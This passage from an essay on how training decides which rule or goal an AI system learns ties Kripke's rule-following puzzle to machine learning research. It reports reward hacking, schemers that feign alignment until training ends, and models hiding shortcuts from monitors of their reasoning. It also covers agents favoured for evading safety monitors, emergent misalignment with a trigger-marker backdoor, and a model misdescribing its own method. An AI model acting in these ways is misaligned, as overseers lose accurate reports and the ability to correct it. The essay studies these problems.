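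Suppose a company trains a coding system on 1,000 tasks and gives one point for each task in which its program passes the tests. In 40 of the tasks, the test itself contains a mistake, so a correct program fails. The system can still pass if it writes code that recognises the test and prints the answer it expects. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a *reward hack*. If the system is competent and tries everything that its motivation favours, the scores come out like this:

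| What the system aims at | Points in training | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 960 | Does what the user wants |
| Reward | 1,000 | May act as though it were still in training |
| A later result that needs power to achieve | 1,000 | Seeks power when it safely can |
| A patchwork of proxies, such as passing whatever test is there | 1,000 | Depends on the proxies |

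A system that aims at a later result, called a *schemer* in the model, earns the points because it has to get through training before it can do anything else. The system with a patchwork of proxies may never consider reward or the future at all. Their training records would be identical, but they could behave very differently once people relied on them. These motivations, unlike reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, may lead to different behavior even in the same environment, as soon as the system believes training is over.

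The table shows what reward favours, which isn't always what training produces. Training can't strengthen a hack that the system never tries, even if the hack would have earned reward, and the system's behaviour may stay close to what it learned from human text. This seems to be true of many current models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. So the system that scored 960 remains a real possibility, particularly if its makers have also trained it on descriptions of how they want it to behave.

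Some people argue that a trained system is more likely to be a schemer than to seek reward, because more goals lead to scheming. A system could aim at very many later results, and almost all of them would make it a schemer, but there is only one reward. Critics object that this count proves little without an account of which motivations neural networks tend to acquire. There are also infinitely many functions like quus, one for each number at which the answers could change, but nobody concludes that a woman who adds correctly probably means one of them rather than addition.

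A more basic limitation is that the model leaves out the possibility that systems change their motivations by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones from other systems through shared memory. Its proponents acknowledge this and say that reflection might be the main influence on a system's motivations. The model is therefore more useful for systems whose motivations stay much as training left them than for systems that reconsider their own aims.

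### Reward-seekers and their neighbours

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from 2026, argues that people who worry about reward-seeking systems define the category too narrowly. Reward-seeking looks plausible because it is one simple goal that works in every training task and doesn't require reasoning through plans for the distant future. At least two other goals have the same advantages.

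One possible goal is to maximize only the reward that follows from the current action. Companies commonly give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, such as one coding task. Each action then leads to the same reward, so a system with this goal behaves exactly like one that aims to maximize reward for the whole episode. The two can behave differently if training scores each action separately. The difference could matter for safety because a single action is rarely enough to do something drastic, though separate actions might still do so together.

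The other is to be the system that the company ends up using. A system can usually achieve this by getting a high reward in training. To distinguish this *influence-seeker* from a reward-seeker, developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the system control of its own reward inside an isolated computer and watch what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker should decline, because it would lose its place if it accepted. A system that wants to do what its developers intend may also decline.

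How developers respond to a failed test therefore matters. Suppose that 60 out of 100 training runs produce a well-behaved system, 30 a reward-seeker and 10 an influence-seeker, and that only the reward-seekers fail the test. If the developers discard the reward-seekers, 10 of the remaining 70 systems are influence-seekers, or about 14 per cent. If they instead train the 30 until they pass, some may become well behaved, but others may become influence-seekers or learn not to believe the offer. If half of the 30 became influence-seekers, all 100 systems would pass the test and 25 of them would be influence-seekers.

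These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Redwood Research also says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and that real systems would probably have mixed motivations. But the argument about selection doesn't depend on the figures. If either of two motivations would lead a system to pass a test, the test can't select between them, and training the system to pass it rewards both.

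### When training acts on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can read it to look for reward hacks. If training also penalizes shortcuts that appear in this reasoning, a model can respond by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about the ones it takes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

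If the 26 per cent rise accurately reflects how many more shortcuts the model took, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, or only a tenth. Hacking words fell much more than that, so the model must also have used fewer of them when it mentioned a shortcut or when it wasn't taking one. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

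In a comparable run at Google, training no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less in the other run. It doesn't show that this pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, which ordinary training for reward might have produced anyway.

By the test of how the system scores, this was a fault in the reward and not goal misgeneralization, because the model could score well by taking a shortcut it didn't mention. Unlike the possible lessons of the beatings at Brandom's hut, the two lessons in Google's run led to different behavior during training. The engineers could tell which lesson the model had learned because they could detect shortcuts without relying on its reasoning.

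In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such results. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each task it finishes. If it obeys a safety rule, it finishes half its tasks and averages 0.5. If it breaks the rule, it finishes all of them but loses a point whenever a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of violations, the agent averages 0.7, so reward favours breaking the rule. Obeying earns more only if the monitor catches more than half of violations, and further training may make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum concludes that reward can favour treating a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. Separate training in obedience may not prevent this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to obey the rule only during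 the obedience training.

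## Why does training settle on one rule among the many that fit?

When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward must explain why a system ends up with one of them. In CoinRun, going for the coin and moving right earned the same reward on almost every training level, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained generally moved right.

Kripke's sceptic relies on a similar tie between plus and quus, which both fit the woman's past answers. Some philosophers reply that plus has an advantage over quus that doesn't come from her record.

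### Addition wins by default

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, reached this reply by considering a general problem about interpreting people. Suppose we know how a woman would behave given any possible evidence, and we want to work out her beliefs and desires. Two different interpretations could fit everything she will ever see and do equally well. On one, she thinks it 90 per cent likely that the inhabitants of a planet nobody will ever observe are happy, and she would be glad if they were. On the other, she thinks it 90 per cent likely that they are miserable, and she would be glad if they were.

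Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planners and rewards raised much the same problem. Lewis's solution is that some contents are more eligible than others because they involve more natural properties. For example, we should interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life if they weren't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were. Naturalness comes in degrees, so addition can be more eligible than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra "or", without being as natural as electric charge.

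Lewis thinks the woman doesn't need what Kripke's sceptic asked her for, which was something about herself that singles out plus. If nothing about her favours either function, she means addition, which "can win by default". She could still mean quus if she deliberately set out to. For example, she might decide to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, and tell herself so explicitly. Addition would then fit her thoughts badly enough to lose its advantage.

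Lewis says that being natural is part of what it takes for something to be the content of a thought at all. He isn't making the psychological claim that people's minds happen to be drawn to natural properties.

Boghossian (2015) considers two ways of defining "natural" so that it favours plus. The first is to define it as whatever distinguishes plus from quus. He compares this to a philosopher who finds that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge and announces that the missing ingredient is called q. The second is to borrow the notion from a theory of physical similarity or of laws, which again raises his doubt that such a notion extends to functions.

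The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects further objections. Carla Merino-Rajme argues that even if naturalness picked out the right function, it would not explain why the woman *ought* to answer 125. Another objection is that she can say at once that 125 accords with what she means, without comparing the naturalness of different functions. People also ordinarily take her word for what she means, although she has no special authority about which functions are natural.

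### Going on in the same way

In a 2023 book on Wittgenstein, James Shaw keeps Lewis's idea but replaces naturalness with the everyday notion of regularity. The woman's past answers include 55 + 55 = 110 and 55 + 56 = 111. If she then answers 113 for 57 + 56, she is doing the same as before, but if she answers 5, she is not. Shaw holds that she means addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good answers she has given. He objects to Lewis that people ignore metaphysical naturalness when they say what someone means.

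Bangu, Shaw and colleagues (2025) debate this proposal in *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules*. Oskari Kuusela objects that what counts as doing the same thing depends on the rule. Wittgenstein's pupil wrote 1004 after 1000 and protested that he had gone on in the same way. Ginsborg imagines the sceptic accepting that addition is the most uniform continuation, but asking how the woman knows she didn't mean the most *quuniform* one. Going on quuniformly means going on in the same way until the numbers reach 57, and then saying 5.

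Shaw answers that Ginsborg's sceptic is asking how the woman can justify her answer, whereas his own theory concerns what makes it true that she meant plus. He adds that she could justify it if she had to, because the sceptic lets her use her present language and so already agrees that addition is the more regular continuation. The sceptic could only doubt that she remembers her past sums or that she understands the word "meaning". Shaw also thinks one can drop the word "ought" and ask which number is the value of "68 + 57" as she meant it. What she ought to do, all things considered, may be something unrelated to the sum, such as leaving to wash the dishes.

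He gives an example in which evidence about past use changes the answer. Suppose the woman learns that a brain injury has made her confuse two similar signs, and that for years she used "+" to multiply. She would naturally conclude that 3,876 is the answer that fits what she meant in the past. This suggests that people go by the pattern in someone's past use when they decide what that person meant.

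Miller also presses the objection about self-knowledge against Shaw. Shaw replies with the example of a child who has learned the word "even" and writes 66 after 64 without consulting anything. Once she also learns to talk about what she *means* by "even", she will say that it covers 66, again without consulting anything. Her statements about her meaning are reliable because learning to make them involves learning to keep them in line with how she uses the word. This seems a good explanation of why her two habits agree, but it doesn't show that either habit is correct for numbers she will never reach.

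Lewis and Shaw both give reasons for setting aside bizarre rules, but the difficult cases in machine learning often involve equally sensible rules. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are both regular, and both can be stated without an extra "or". To predict which one a system will learn, an engineer has to look at how it learns.

### What a learning method prefers

A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it select some of the functions that fit its data over others. Any method that gives answers in new cases must have such a bias, because its data are consistent with every possible answer to those cases. For example, two methods can fit the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) exactly and still disagree at x = 4. A method that draws the best straight line predicts 8, while one that copies the answer of the nearest known point predicts 6.

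A very simple version of the tidying robot shows how training can produce a preference that nobody chose. This robot gives every place in the room a score and carries the toy to the place with the highest one:

score = w₁ × (box signal) + w₂ × (door signal)

In the training rooms the toy box is always beside the door, so the robot detects them together. Beside the door, the box signal is 1 and the door signal is 2, because a door is bigger. Elsewhere both signals are 0. The weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0, and training adjusts them until the place beside the door scores 1. Any weights for which w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 meet this condition. For example, a robot with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 responds only to the box, and one with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5 responds only to the door.

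The usual training procedure is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here it changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁. Training stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. In the family's playroom, the box is under the window and scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The door scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the robot takes the toys to the door.

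The starting weights also affect which rule training settles on. Suppose earlier training on another task has already raised w₁ to 0.6. The place beside the door then scores 0.6 at the start, so the new training only has to add 0.4. Training stops at w₁ = 0.68 and w₂ = 0.16, so in the playroom the box scores 0.68 and the door 0.32. This robot takes the toys to the box, even though its new training was the same.

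Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so it is harder to calculate which functions they tend to learn. But the same kinds of cause affect which function a network ends up with: its design, the training procedure and whatever it learned earlier.

Inductive bias selects one candidate when the evidence leaves several, which is some of what Lewis wanted naturalness to do for meaning. But the bias depends on the learning method, and another method may select a different function. Inductive bias also explains only what a system learns, not whether it should have learned that. For example, it can explain why the robot prefers the door even though the toys belong elsewhere.

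### Counting the rules that fit

Counting the functions that fit the training data is a poor way to predict what a system will learn, because training does not choose evenly among them. Take the small network that adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and suppose its training includes 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs. If each output can be any whole number from 0 to 198, each remaining pair has 199 possible answers, so about 10^11,494 functions fit the training data. Only one of them is addition. Picking one of these functions at random would get about 25 of the 5,000 remaining sums right.

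Networks often do far better than this, as the models tested by Barman and colleagues did on numbers no longer than those in training. So the large number of deviant functions doesn't show that a network is likely to learn one. But those models failed on longer numbers, so they had learned a function roughly like quus.

Another argument that relies on counting is that training may well produce a schemer because so many goals lead to scheming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a cautious version of this argument in 2023. He claimed that because there are so many ways to end up with a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them all. He didn't assume that training is equally likely to choose each goal.

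Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks always memorize their training data and fail on everything else. Vastly more functions do this than generalize well, yet networks regularly generalize. They concluded that counting goals provides no evidence of scheming.

A count can still matter if we combine it with a bias. Suppose a method gives each function a weight of 1/2^L, where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the function. Describing a function like quus takes the bits for plus, say 12 more for the extra clause, and some more for the number at which the answers change. If each such number has its own code, and no code is the beginning of another, the weights for these codes can't add up to more than 1, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. The infinitely many functions like quus therefore have, together, at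 most 1/2^12, or 1/4,096, of the weight of plus.

The same calculation can go the other way for goals. Suppose that aiming at reward takes 10 bits to describe, and that there are 32,768 later results a schemer might aim at. If each result takes 20 bits, together they have 32 times the weight of aiming at reward. If each takes 30 bits, the same 32,768 results have only a thirty-second of its weight. Nobody knows the real figures, or even whether a network's bias is much like a preference for short descriptions.

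Belrose and Pope therefore seem right that a count alone proves very little. But the fact that neural networks generalize well is only limited comfort. The CoinRun agent also generalized well, in that it moved to the right past obstacles it had never seen. Evidence that networks avoid memorizing doesn't show which of two smooth and sensible rules they will learn.

### From insecure code to bad advice

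Experiments on language models offer some evidence about this. In *fine-tuning*, engineers take a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code. Afterwards, the models also behaved badly on unrelated questions, for instance by promoting anti-human views. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

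At least two rules fit such examples. One is to write insecure code when asked for code and to be helpful otherwise. Another is to act badly towards users in general. The examples contain only requests for code, so they don't favour either rule. Betley and colleagues also tried examples in which the user wanted insecure code for teaching. Training on these made the broad misconduct much less severe, even though the assistant in them still wrote insecure code.

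Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that models pick up on an apparent bad intention behind the training examples. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but a teacher who supplies a flawed example on request probably isn't. A model may have learned this difference from human text, in which case fine-tuning it on code with secretly inserted flaws would push it towards malice in general.

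But misconduct can also spread from examples that contain nothing malicious. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some broad misconduct, while a similar set of popular tastes did not. It is rather a stretch to explain this by saying that the model treats odd tastes as a sign of bad character.

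The broad rule may be easier to learn than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their co-authors have argued that it is, because broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If they are right, training has an inductive bias toward the broad rule, and engineers who wanted a model with one narrow fault would have to work against that bias.

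"Broad" may be misleading, however. To examine how far the misconduct spreads, Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and kept 822 that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal representation of each prompt, which is a long list of numbers, and measured its distance from the average for the fine-tuning examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100.

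The farther a prompt was from the fine-tuning examples, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 means that greater distance always went with a lower harmfulness score. For the original models it was only −0.07. The relation is probably looser for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation. They found the same pattern across many other layers.

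Part of the effect may also come from how open-ended the prompts are, since open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. For the three sets of training examples that contained bad advice, the nearest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended. This wasn't so for insecure code, but distance still predicted harm there, so distance itself seems to matter, at least in that case.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the content of the examples but changed their form, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. Changing the form cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. The rate fell both when they turned advice into code and when they turned insecure code into advice. The natural explanation, that code is less like the test questions than advice is, predicts only the first result. Perhaps the rewriting altered more than the form,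 for instance by making the flaws in the code easier to see.

Li and colleagues also question the idea that fine-tuning gives the model an "evil persona", a single character that it adopts everywhere. Earlier work had found a direction in a network's internal activity that seemed to correspond to misalignment, and reported that models trained on different bad examples shared it. Li and colleagues found that the directions were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it misbehaved more.

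These results count against the idea that every such model learns the same single rule of malice. They are compatible with several related rules, each broader than its training examples but far from universal. Similarly, the guard's beatings at Brandom's hut could have taught a villager something broader than "bring an oak leaf" without teaching her to carry a plant everywhere.

### The same answers under a different instruction

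If the context of an example affects what a model learns from it, engineers can try changing the context. Tan and colleagues do this with a method called *inoculation prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction to the examples that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn. After fine-tuning, they remove the instruction and test whether the trait remains.

Researchers first trained GPT-4.1, a model made by OpenAI, on short mathematics problems whose correct answers were written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversation. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and in lower case.

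In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

In the experiment with capitals, every training example told the model to speak Spanish, and every answer was in Spanish. No example lacked the instruction, so the examples fit both "speak Spanish when told to" and "always speak Spanish", and the instruction alone didn't rule out the unwanted habit. Yet the model spoke English when the instruction was removed, so its inductive bias must have favoured the conditional rule.

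Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. The original model would already speak Spanish if told to, so fine-tuning has little left to change. In the simple robot, for example, if a spoken instruction already gave the place beside the door a score of 0.9, training would have to add only 0.1. The weights for the box and the door would stay small, and without the instruction the robot would hardly respond to either.

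The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers for three datasets (insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular tastes). The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. For example, a model trained on insecure code kept writing insecure code when the instruction was absent.

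The instruction's wording matters. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure examples with a special marker in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model misbehaved when the marker appeared. An instruction that described the assistant as evil *only when an unusual marker appears* largely prevented this, but one that just called it evil was much less effective.

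Inoculation has limits. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well, though this didn't happen in a smaller model. More worryingly, models inoculated while training on insecure code could still show broad misconduct if a later instruction told them that they write insecure code. That instruction called only for bad code and hadn't appeared in training. Tan and colleagues can't fully explain this, but it suggests at least that inoculation can leave a trait in place under conditions that nobody has described.

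### Writing the rule down

Since a sentence can change which rule a model learns, developers can try writing down the rule they want. AI companies publish *model specifications*, documents that set out how their models should behave, and train models to follow them. This excludes many possible rules. A robot that could understand "put the toys in the box, wherever it is" would be much less likely to heap them beside the door.

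But a sentence affects a model only through what the model has already learned to do with it. Tan and colleagues taught one model to write in capitals whenever it read "You are Alice". An inoculation that relied on an artificial association like this one worked only after the model had learned it. Ordinary words have far richer associations, which the model also learned from earlier training on a finite amount of text.

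*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested how well specifications settle difficult cases by comparing twelve leading language models' responses to more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another. Models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as they did elsewhere.

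Some of this increase is expected. If a specification allows only one of two responses and the models split evenly between them, half the models must violate it. But the study also traced inconsistent behaviour to the specifications. Some principles contradicted one another, some were too vague to distinguish better responses from worse, and some were open to more than one interpretation.

Suppose a specification tells two models to be honest and kind. A woman gives both of them her late father's letters and asks whether he loved her sister more. One says the letters suggest he did, and the other says letters can't settle such a question. Both answers are defensible under the specification. The company could add a sentence about bereaved relatives, but the models would have to interpret that sentence too, just as each new rule in Brandom's regress needs another rule for applying it.

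Language models, like the guests at the hostel, often apply words in much the same way because they learn from similar text. But the study found that families of models differ systematically in which values they put first, even when their training had similar aims. The rest of a model's training will determine whatever its specification leaves open.

The study recommends using disagreements between models to find the passages that need clarifying. This seems sensible, and much less trouble than waiting for users to find them. The method will miss cases where a shared bias leads all the models to the same answer and the company didn't intend it. Similarly, if everyone in a village forgot to carry when adding, nobody there would notice that 19 + 19 isn't 28.

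## Can tests or inspection show which rule a model has learned?

If everyone in a village forgot to carry when adding, a visitor could reveal the mistake by asking for 19 + 19. Addition suits this kind of test because people agree on the right answers, however long the numbers are. A model that has learned to add, rather than only to handle sums like those in its training, should also be able to add longer numbers.

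Barman and colleagues trained six language models on 50,000 sums each. The longest numbers in training had 6 digits for the three smallest models, 15 for Llama-3.2-1B, 20 for Qwen3-0.6B and 30 for Lucie-7B. Each model then faced new sums, some of the trained lengths and some with numbers up to four digits longer. An answer counted only if every digit was right. The experimenters trained each model on ordinary text and then again with extra help in representing numbers. These are the results for four of the six:

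| Model and help given | Longest numbers in training | Right at trained lengths | Right with 1–2 more digits | Right with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, none | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number codes | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
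| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number codes | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, none | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number codes | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The column decoder gave the model each number already sorted into columns and produced the answer from right to left, starting with the units. The number codes added a numerical signal to the ordinary text. The column labels only marked each digit's column.

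Occasional slips can't explain how steeply the scores fall beyond the trained lengths. Without help, Lucie-7B got 1.4 per cent of sums of up to 30 digits wrong, but nearly 98 per cent of the longest sums. If it had made mistakes at a constant rate per column, its error rate would have risen to only perhaps 2 or 3 per cent at 34 digits.

It isn't clear why the models fail on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate trouble reading long numbers from trouble adding them. Reading seems to have been a large part of the problem for Qwen3-0.6B, since the column labels raised its score on the longest sums from 0 to 34 per cent even though they contain no information about carrying.

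Barman and colleagues tried their other remedies on a different question, whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B the procedure: assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number. They also trained small networks to write down the running answer after each number, and tried a different formula for how a network weighs what it has read. Stating the rule helped with short and medium lists, and training on the written steps helped with longer ones, but accuracy still collapsed on long enough lists.

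A separate test measured whether models could take a general formula from one problem and use it in another. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to write the formula (a − b − c)d for her income and then apply it to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. Over 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly about equally often (91.6 and 90.2 per cent). When they had to use their own formulas, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B scored 72.0 per cent.

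With quantities of up to 13 digits, even Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 43.5 per cent, although it had written the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It did hardly better, at 45.3 per cent, when it received the same quantities and solved the problem directly. So the errors probably came from the long arithmetic rather than the step from eggs to ceramics. The Qwen models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which probably made the arithmetic harder.

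The largest models in any of these tests were Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. Both are much less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, and the results don't show how those systems would do.

Even if the model scored perfectly, the sceptic could still propose a function that changes at some length greater than those tested. But engineers can also look inside the model to see how it gets its answers.

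### Reading a method from the weights

The best-known attempt concerned *modular addition*, which is how people add hours on a clock face. On a clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Small networks trained on such sums had learned their training examples but failed on all the others, then much later had begun to get the others right. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), this was discovered because a researcher went on holiday and left a network training. A memorised list and a general method give the same answers on the training sums, so the training score alone would not have revealed the change.

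In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method from the inside of such a network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it as rotation. On a 12-hour dial it would go like this:

1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.
2. It combines the points so that their angles add up. It can do this by multiplying coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and there is a similar formula for the sine. The total is 420°, or one full turn and 60°.
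3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of its distance from that total. The number at 60° is 2, which gets the highest score.

With more numbers, one circle isn't enough. If there are 59, neighbouring answers are only about 6° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the one next to it scores 0.994. The network therefore uses several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle ten times as fast, the neighbour is 61° away and scores only 0.48. Only the right answer scores 1 on both circles. An answer that is wrong by 6, for example, scores 0.994 on the fast circle but only 0.80 on the slow one.

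According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight of these speeds and confirmed their account by disabling parts of the network. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that setting up a network differently could lead it to a different method. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza, and found that one network could contain both.

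The Pizza adds the coordinates of the two points instead of their angles. For 9 and 5, this gives a point at 210°, halfway between them, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. The further apart the two numbers are, the nearer the new point is to the centre. For opposites, such as 9 and 3, the point is at the centre and has no direction, so the network has to use its other circles.

Later evidence counts against the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons together, including groups from a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. If the Clock network added angles, its points should have formed a ring, but they formed the same filled disc as the Pizza network's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network add coordinates, and that the Clock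 is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

These researchers had complete access to the networks and still disagreed about how the networks add. But they made progress by analysing the same weights in new ways, which suggests ordinary underdetermination rather than the absence of a fact about how the networks add. They never disagreed about *what* the networks compute, since 59 numbers give only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, and anyone can check them all. The method of addition matters more in a language model, where knowing it may help predict how the model will handle sums that nobody has tried.

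### Months, carries and slips

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months as points on one.

They tested this account by copying part of the network's internal activity from one question into another. When they copied activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer February. The copying didn't always work, and sometimes the answer was 114 instead of 14. Still, they found that only 28 neurons in one layer did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

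The same technique can locate a mistake. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model answers wrongly. October is the tenth month, so the sum should be 30. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activity from questions that the model had answered wrongly into plain sums, the model gave the correct total 63 per cent of the time. In those cases it had added correctly and failed only to convert the total into a month, though someone who saw only the wrong months might have concluded that it couldn't add.

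This is good evidence about the cases Feucht and colleagues tried, in which the plain sums used numbers from 1 to 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* treats the shared mechanism as a reason to trust the model with new sums, but only insofar as the model keeps using it and it controls the answer. Finding the 28 neurons doesn't show whether the model would still rely on them for a sum with 30 digits.

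Some models may also have no single method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a dispute between researchers who think language models add by an algorithm and others who think they use a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together usually give the right answer. On the second view, a model could conform to addition over a wide range without containing anything that corresponds to the whole rule.

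Inspection can help distinguish a slip from a different rule. *Close enough?* (2026) reports work by Wen and colleagues on long sums, such as those with ten digits, in which the errors tend to be off by one. They attribute these errors to noise that pushes an internal signal for the carry over the boundary between one digit and the next. A signal that is usually right and occasionally disturbed looks much more like a slip than Smith's steady failure to carry. But, as Kripke argued about machines, calling it a disturbance assumes what the signal is supposed to do.

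### The method a model describes

Asking a model how it adds is much easier than inspecting it, but its answer may not match what inspection finds. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

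*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains that circuit tracing replaces parts of the network with simpler components that researchers have trained to give the same outputs, so it describes a close imitation rather than the model itself. Even so, the model doesn't seem to have reached 95 by carrying.

The model's answer conformed to the rule it stated, but that rule apparently didn't produce the answer. The model's explanation needn't have been a lie. The model probably learned how to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and nothing forced the two to match. Similarly, a woman may see at a glance that 99 + 99 is 198 and then show a child how to carry.

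Carrying could still be her standard even though she didn't use it. If her quick answer differed from the result on paper, she would check both and correct one of them. This suggests that seeing what a model does when its stated method and its answer disagree is a better test than asking how it got the answer.

Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition and told it to write out every step before the answer. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps led to 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460, without resolving the discrepancy. In a test of 1,000 sums, it gave 594 correct answers, of which only 28 matched the result of its written steps. Something other than those steps produced the other 566. So for this model, at least, a correct answer below a correct statement of the rule is poor evidence that the model used the rule.

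### From sums to goals

Finding a goal inside a network is harder than finding a sum. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that knowing which concepts are active doesn't tell us which proposition the system represents. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough to identify a goal, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal.

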